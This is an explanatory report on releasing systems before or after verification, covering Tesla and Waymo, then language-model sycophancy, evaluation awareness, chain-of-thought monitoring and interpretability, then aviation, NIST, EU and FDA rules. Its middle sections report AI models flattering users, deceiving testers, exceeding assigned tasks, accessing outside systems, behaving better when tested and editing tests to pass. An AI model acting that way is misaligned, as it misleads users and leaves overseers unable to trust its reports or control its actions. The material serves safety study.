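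Tesla sold its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to the public years before it strengthened its checks on drivers' attention. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Its safety therefore depends both on the software and on whether drivers' trust matches what the system can do.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because its checks on drivers did not do enough to prevent misuse of automatic steering. The remedy was a software update that Tesla could send to cars remotely. It made the warnings more prominent and the checks stricter, and drivers who repeatedly failed the checks could lose access to the feature.

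In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was enough, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, was still a political issue in September 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a lawmaker called on NHTSA to act on it.

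Fatal crashes also continued. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car that left a Missouri highway, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another crash that killed a man. Tesla reported in its filings that driver assistance was engaged in both cases, but it redacted some of the information. These reports do not establish that the software caused the crashes, or that the 2023 remedy failed to reduce crashes.

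Early sales made the system harder to change in two ways. A software update can make a warning louder, but it cannot add a driver-facing camera to an older car that lacks one. Drivers had also formed habits, and the laboratory studies of over-reliance suggest that people correct such habits mainly when they get clear feedback, whereas a driver who looks away for ten seconds and arrives safely gets feedback that suggests the habit is harmless.

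Early sales also gave Tesla driving data from far more cars than any test fleet could include, but outsiders can make little use of the data to verify the system. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles their vehicles drive. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

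Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of its newer Cybercabs on September 3, 2026, after certifying that they met federal safety standards. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the regulator opened an audit of the evidence behind the certification on the day service began. If the audit found that the cars needed a human driver, a software update alone could not provide the controls.

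### Waymo's expansion by stages

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, took a more gradual route. It runs its own fleet of driverless taxis and opened the service to the public one city at a time. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give the miles it drove without a human driver:

| City | Miles in first year | Miles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 (2020) | 20.9 million |
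| San Francisco | 70,000 (2022) | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 (2023) | 5.0 million |

Starting small limits the damage from a mistake. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about half a crash in 70,000 miles. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have had only about five injury crashes in that first year. But a new service's lack of crashes over so short a distance is weak evidence that it is safe.

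Waymo uses other evidence besides road experience. Before it releases a new version of its driving system, it prepares a safety case, a written argument with test results for why the system is safe enough to use. Waymo describes its crash statistics as validation after deployment, which also tests whether its earlier judgements were sound.

California adds its own approval stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025. Waymo then submitted its passenger safety plan to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which approved it in August 2026, almost nine months after the first approval.

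### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction is

$$1-\frac{0.67}{3.77}\approx 82\%$$

or about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common.

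The human rate is partly an estimate, because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

Independent research supports the result. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, read reports of automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

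In some places, the result depends heavily on which human crash rate is used for comparison. For San Francisco, the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by Waymo's figures, and about 76% fewer by the IIHS's.

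Both comparisons favour Waymo, but both have limitations. Many of its cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The IIHS study included only 64 Waymo crashes, and its judgements depended on reports that companies had partly redacted.

### Closed freeway lanes

The 82% figure applies only to ordinary streets. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there, and the trouble that followed came from a situation that its crash statistics did not cover:

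| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | After cars enter construction zones, Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars over the problem |
| Late July | Freeway rides gradually return |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
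| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet |

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes cars that drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In the autumn, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state called the freeway service an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

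One of the November recalls concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed this before it filed the recall, which covered 4,488 cars. Waymo had no fix for closed freeway lanes, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would have counted as a crash in Waymo's statistics. A car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone leaves the crash rate unchanged. Field data can therefore look excellent while a serious weakness remains, especially if the weakness appears only in rare situations.

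The episode also shows that fixing a system after deployment can take several attempts. Waymo made changes after the incidents in May, but Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that the last three cars entered closed lanes only days after a further update in November. Waymo can still test on freeways with staff behind the wheel, and the state will lift the ban if the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

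### How many miles verification needs

The best argument for early use is that some evidence is available only from driving on a huge scale. Suppose a certain kind of crash happens to human drivers r times per mile. If an automated car drives m miles without such a crash, a developer can be 95% confident that the car's rate is below the human one when

$$e^{-rm}\leq 0.05,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad m\geq\frac{3}{r}\ \text{approximately}$$

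Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles. Testers would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system's rate is no higher. If fatal crashes alone happen about once every 100 million miles, the same test for fatal crashes would take 300 million miles without one. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need 30 years to drive that far.

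Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Its software has also changed many times. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions, since today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies to such objections that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them by software version would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison.

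Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND modelled the early release of self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that it would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones, because people would keep crashing in the meantime.

The case for early use assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, which is what verification is meant to test. A large advantage like Waymo's shows up fairly quickly, but a company would have to drive well over a billion miles to distinguish a 10% reduction in serious crashes from chance. If its cars were 10% worse than human drivers, they might cause hundreds of extra crashes, including minor ones, before the company could be sure. The case is therefore weakest for a system that is only slightly better than people, unless other tests provide good evidence beforehand.

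### What else separates Tesla from Waymo

Waymo has a better public record than Tesla, but the order in which they tested and released their systems is only one possible reason. Tesla's driver assistance relies on a person to supervise it, while Waymo's cars drive themselves within areas the company chooses. They also use different sensors and operate on different roads. Waymo could afford to run a small service for years, whereas Tesla sells cars to the public. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to release the same system in two similar places, with wide sales first in one and staged tests first in the other.

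Waymo is also a company whose driverless programme has survived. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's shut down after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Cruise did not publish enough mileage for anyone to compare its crash rate with Waymo's. A study of the companies still on the road would miss those whose early use of public streets ended in failure, a much greater loss than a delay.

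Ownership may explain much of why some companies could correct their mistakes more easily than others. Waymo owns its taxis, so it could stop all driverless freeway rides within days. Tesla had already sold its cars, and owners could decline part of its remedy. Epic's customers likewise decide when to replace the old sepsis model. A developer that can still restrict or withdraw its system after release can leave more to be learned from early use, but its customers then depend on a service that may end suddenly.

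## Deployed language models: user approval, release tests and readable reasoning

OpenAI runs its chatbot, ChatGPT, on its own computers, so it can replace the model behind it for every user within about a day. It replaced the model in April 2025, after releasing an update that users had liked in a trial but that flattered them too much. In September 2026 it cancelled a different release because of its own safety tests. OpenAI and its competitors also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out, but later training could make this form of explanation less useful.

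### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for these updates used several reward signals to rate the model's answers, for example on whether they were correct, safe and popular with users.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

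An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Someone asks whether to quit their job that day. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight on the main signal falls below two thirds, even if neither signal is faulty. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful, since they usually mean that something went wrong. But people often rate an answer before they can know whether its advice was good, and in the chatbot experiments described earlier, people without that knowledge were poor judges of an assistant.

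### The checks that the update passed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. The results were generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

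OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

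OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials looked good. It planned to offer some updates first to users who volunteered to give direct feedback.

In this case, user approval clearly outweighed a warning about quality, but the case is weaker evidence about the order in which these goals are pursued. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it did not postpone one until after the launch. Such a test could have caught the problem before release, or at least shown OpenAI what the expert testers had noticed. And because the old version was still available, the software itself was returned to its earlier state.

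### What the rollback could not undo

Restoring the old model did not withdraw the advice the new one had already given. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT responded with slogans that praised hunger. Someone with a real eating disorder might have acted on such an answer before Monday.

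*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 of them had followed a harmful answer, 5,000 people would have been affected, so even a quick reversal can come too late for many people. OpenAI's longer account gives no estimate of the actual rate.

Some effects on users' trust may also have lasted. A few people probably became more wary of ChatGPT, which may have been healthy, while others may have found the restored version cold. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Later models could also have picked up the problem if OpenAI had trained them on uncorrected ratings from those days.

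### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, so a poor result would not necessarily have stopped a launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of a poor result. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back.

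OpenAI gave up a potentially valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. People expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Exceeding instructions could also do the most damage in this kind of work, because nobody would be watching each step.

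The two episodes differ in more than the order of the checks. GPT-4o's faults were in its manner and advice, while GPT-6.1 Astra's concerned unauthorised actions. OpenAI was also under more pressure by the time of the Astra decision. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI responded by tightening security and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Its 2025 promise to let deception block a launch may have influenced the decision about Astra, but these later events may have too.

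Testing first has drawbacks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The delay for customers may have been short, however. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. If this was essentially GPT-6.1 with its faults corrected, the tests delayed the release by a month or two. But if OpenAI had to train it differently and give up some abilities, the tests changed the final system. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because they would need to compare the two models and cannot use GPT-6.1, which was shelved.

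Cancelling a release also leaves the model inside the company, where employees might still use it. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe there too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the cancellation, proposes an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that a distant goal because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

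### When a model recognises the test

A good test result can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this happening with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested and choosing the most ethical action in response.

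Anthropic's interpretability team found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was linked to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model worked. In symbols,

$$h' = h-\alpha v$$

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point, v is the pattern and α sets how much of it to remove. With the pattern reduced, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

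The true rate outside the tests could still be higher or lower, because the correction was only partial and changing a model's internal activity can disturb more than its awareness of a test. But the result shows that a perfect score was not enough to establish robustness. A company that wants to test robustness first may need some interpretability work to find out what its tests have measured.

This problem affects failed tests less. If a model deceives its testers even though it might have recognised the test, the developer has little reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI did, was therefore easier to justify than releasing a model with a perfect score would be.

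### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read these steps and check them for problems. For example, a coding assistant might write that it cannot fix a bug and will instead edit the test so that the program appears to work. A monitor that saw only the final code might miss this.

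Monitorability is how well this written reasoning lets an observer tell what a model is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly, to include what observers can learn from a model's actions and other evidence.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning is useful because models need it for difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When a task is hard enough to require this, some of the model's work is visible.

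The same paper calls this opportunity fragile. Developers did not design written reasoning as a safety feature, and nothing guarantees that it will survive changes made for other reasons. More reinforcement learning, or training that puts pressure on the reasoning itself, could make it less informative. Developers might also adopt designs in which models reason in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure monitorability regularly and consider the results before deciding how to train or release a model.

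Anthropic reported that about 8% of training episodes for some of its 2026 models exposed the models' reasoning to the reward signal, with uncertain effects.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

In December 2025, Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested how much monitors could learn from models' reasoning. It used three kinds of test:

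- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes to the solution, and the monitor has to identify the route.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to tell whether the finished work has a certain property, such as containing a cheat.

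The researchers scored the results by multiplying the share of positive cases that the monitor identified by the share of negative cases that it correctly cleared:

$$\text{score}=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest answers scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero because it clears no honest ones.

Most of the models were fairly monitorable, though none perfectly so. In practical settings, monitors that had access to the reasoning did better than monitors that had access only to actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not reduce monitorability by much, though many researchers had expected worse.

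Scale was more of a concern, but Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length. The smaller model could match the larger one's abilities and be easier to monitor, but would use more computing power for each answer. They also found that asking the model follow-up questions, or letting a weaker monitor reason for longer, could recover some information afterwards.

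These results cover models from 2025, and newer models appear harder to monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Successive models differ in size, data and training, so these comparisons cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

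### Whether lost readability could be recovered

The reason models become harder to monitor matters for the question of order. If it is simply that they can do more without writing out their reasoning, then greater ability makes them harder to monitor, and developers could not avoid this by studying the models' reasoning earlier. They could only use a less capable model, or spend more compute to have a smaller one reason at greater length.

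If a particular training choice reduces monitorability, developers can avoid it, and order may matter. A team that measured monitorability before and after each stage could stop when it fell, while a team that tested only the finished model might find that several stages had contributed and have to repeat most of the training. For a single model, this would usually be an expensive delay rather than a permanent loss, because developers can restart from a copy saved at an earlier stage.

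Foreclosure becomes more likely when a company has built its products around a model that is hard to monitor. Returning to an earlier copy could then mean giving up months of progress while competitors moved ahead. Economists describe a similar lock-in, but there seems to be no public case involving readable reasoning yet. Guan and colleagues measured models at different points in training but did not apply the same training stages in different orders, so their work does not settle the matter either.

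Developers are relying more heavily on monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists expanded monitoring of this kind among the company's main safeguards. Heavier reliance leaves a company with more to lose if the next model's reasoning is less informative. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

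According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that competing developers agree on limits to their models' abilities and prove that their safeguards work before going past each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. This would put one form of explainability ahead of new abilities, but the proposal does not yet specify how to measure monitorability or what score would be good enough.

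### How much explanation can deliver today

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need to look inside the model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' unwritten reasoning and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

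This was partly because investigators wanted to know why Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It was also because researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are having more success translating pieces of its internal activity into ordinary language.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Both leading teams had good reasons to defend their original plans, but they decided that full explanation would not arrive soon enough to guide present decisions.

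Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present one of the newer translation tools. It has two parts, both starting as copies of the language model under study. The first, V, turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a short written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, which in simplified form means minimising

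$$\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

If the description leaves out something important, R cannot reconstruct it, so training should encourage informative descriptions. The sparse autoencoders discussed earlier work on the same principle, but they produce a list of numbered features that someone then has to interpret, whereas this method produces a description in words.

Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model's output did not mention this. In a separate test, AI agents searched for the problem in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

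The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could allow a good reconstruction and still contain a wrong detail, so the researchers checked important findings in other ways. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its products, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

That role would be hard, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor would flag 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

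| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Staff would have to examine over 10,000 alerts to find the 90 that mattered, and ten harmful actions would still get through. Such a monitor could be very useful as an extra check alongside restricted permissions and ordinary tests. If it were the only safeguard, a single missed action might cause serious damage.

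Putting explainability first can therefore give developers much useful information before launch, including warnings that a test result is misleading and clues about why a model misbehaves. But no existing method offers the completeness that engineers achieved with the tables at Darlington, so a developer who required it before release could not release any model.

Some researchers, such as Cammarata, are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. After design improvements of a kind that others had introduced to help deep networks learn, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, even though the model's size and training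 data were unchanged. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in very large language models.

The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in interpretability. Understanding most neurons individually would also not be enough to predict what billions of them do together. But if the finding about InceptionV1 holds more widely, basic design choices made before training could improve interpretability more than tools applied to a finished model, and developers would have a stronger reason to consider interpretability from the start.

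## Which properties regulations and standards require first

Regulators seldom rank robustness, explainability and user trust. They mostly decide how much evidence a developer must provide before anyone uses a system and how much can come later. Aviation authorities want nearly all of it before use. EU law will require several properties together before sale, and US policy on the most capable AI models leaves the timing largely to the companies.

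Rules and standards show what their drafters intended, but not whether the required order produces better systems. Even in aviation, the main software standard, DO-178C, leaves implicit much of the argument for why following it should make software safe enough to fly. NASA researchers had to reconstruct that argument in a report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Airliners built under the standard have a very good safety record, but there is no comparable fleet built without it to compare them with.

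### How DO-178C links requirements, code and tests

Manufacturers normally use DO-178C, published in 2011, to get approval for software on aircraft. The amount of evidence they need depends on the worst thing a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself |
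| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The evidence links each requirement to code and tests. For example, a high-level requirement might be that a warning sounds when cabin pressure falls too low. Low-level requirements then give the exact pressure, how long the low reading must last and which sensors count. Each of these leads to particular lines of code and has its own tests. An inspector can trace a requirement to its code and test results, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

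Developers write the tests from the requirements rather than from the code, then check which parts of the code the tests ran. If a part never ran, the tests may have missed a case, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose, in which case it should be removed.

DO-178C does not impose a single sequence of work. Developers can build in cycles and can write a test before or after the code it checks. But they have to agree on a plan with the authority, decide what must be ready before each stage begins, and complete the chain before the software is approved.

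### Software written before the evidence existed

The standard also covers software developed earlier without all this evidence. Developers can reverse-engineer missing requirements and design documents from the code. They can also ask the authority to count the software's record in service as evidence, if it ran under similar conditions and users reported its faults reliably. Aviation regulators therefore allow late verification, but they require it to meet the same objectives, so the developer has to do any extra work the delay causes.

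If an engineer reverse engineers the requirements by writing down what the code does, the code will match them even when both are wrong. The Darlington inspectors reduced this risk by taking the requirements from other documents, but a buyer without access to the code, like the UK ministry with its Chinooks, cannot compare the code with the requirements.

The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) allows a company to keep using a process that it set up under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, for some new projects. The process must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used it for certified software at the same level or a higher one. If the new project will use newer techniques, such as formal methods, the company's existing process for them must also have been approved earlier. The FAA thus accepts a good record as evidence of how a company works, but the new software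 still needs its own requirements and tests.

### Machine learning in aircraft

An inspector cannot trace a weight in a neural network to a requirement that explains why it is there, as they could with a line of conventional code. Checking which code the tests ran is also much less useful, because a program that runs a network does much the same multiplications for every input. A few tests could run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network recognises a runway in fog.

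The replacement rules are still unfinished. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write one document on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE will call it ARP6983, and EUROCAE will call it ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), and late in 2025 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft.

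The European aviation agency, EASA, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. The requirements increase with the AI's authority and its effect on safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

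An earlier concept paper from EASA shows where the agency places each property. It starts with an analysis of safety, security and ethics. Next comes learning assurance, which replaces the link between requirements and code with evidence about how the model learned:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the model has to work.
2. They collect data and check that it represents those conditions.
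3. They train the model and verify it, including its stability when inputs vary.
4. They convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft and verify that version again.
5. Someone independent checks the data and the learning process.

Explainability appears in two places. Explanations for engineers and accident investigators come under AI assurance, with learning assurance. Explanations for pilots and other users come later, under human factors, with alert design and error handling.

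A team need not follow the order of the chapters and could design a cockpit display while still collecting data. But the division suggests that EASA considers explainability useful for different reasons at different times. In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation organisation, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person also needs training, clear responsibility and a way to override the system.

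### Validity as the base in the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) comes closest to ranking the properties. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats one, "valid and reliable", as the base for the others. A valid system meets the needs of its intended use, and a reliable one keeps doing so without failing.

Robustness in varied conditions is part of this base. Resistance to attackers falls under a separate characteristic, security and resilience, and explainability is also a separate characteristic. User trust is not on the list because all seven are characteristics of the system.

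This ranking is logical, because a clear explanation of a warning score does not make the score useful if it is no better than guessing. But the framework doesn't require teams to work in that order. Once an organisation has assigned responsibility for managing risk, it can carry out the other functions (understanding the context, measuring risks and managing them) in any order. NIST also describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, so establishing validity alone is not enough.

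The framework is voluntary. An organisation that follows it is supposed to decide whether to go ahead with development or deployment, but NIST cannot enforce the decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 makes no single property the base. Before a company sells a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the system must meet several requirements together:

- It must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly.
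- People must be able to oversee it, disregard its output and stop it.
- It must be suitably accurate, cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks, including adversarial examples.

The requirement for human oversight is close to a requirement for calibrated trust, because companies must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A company would still break the law if its system passed every robustness test but nobody could interpret the results.

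The company can do this work in any order, as long as it finishes before selling the system. For most stand-alone systems it assesses its own compliance, but many products, such as medical devices, also need approval from an outside body.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, moved both deadlines:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
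|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for recruitment or credit assessment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Part of a product with its own safety rules, such as a medical device | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay was meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The European Commission originally wanted the rules to start earlier if this material was ready. The law had set deadlines for evidence before anyone had decided in detail what that evidence should be.

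The delay also affects systems already in use. Under the original Act, a high-risk system sold before the deadline had to comply only if its design later changed significantly, but systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendment moved the cut-off for existing systems to match the new dates, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

Suppose two companies sell identical recruitment programs to private employers, one starting in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second company has to meet the requirements at launch. The first can avoid them as long as it doesn't change the design, although other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

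This creates an incentive the drafters presumably did not want. If the first company finds that its program fails on unusual CVs, a thorough redesign could make the whole Act apply to that program, while a small patch might not, so the company may choose the patch. This would be an order effect as well as a delay, much like the freeze on changes to the first Darlington software.

### Planned changes to medical devices

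The FDA requires some evidence about a medical device before release and some after. A company needs clearance before it sells most AI devices, but it usually does not need to run a new patient trial.

Since the law changed in December 2022, a company has also been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for later changes, called a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan has three parts, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

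For example, the maker of a device that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. If a version detected only 88%, the company could not release it under the plan.

The company verifies each new version after the device is in use, but it must choose the test and the pass mark in advance. This removes the temptation to lower the standard after a disappointing result. It also makes it easier to improve the model later, which should reduce the risk that a hospital is left with an outdated one.

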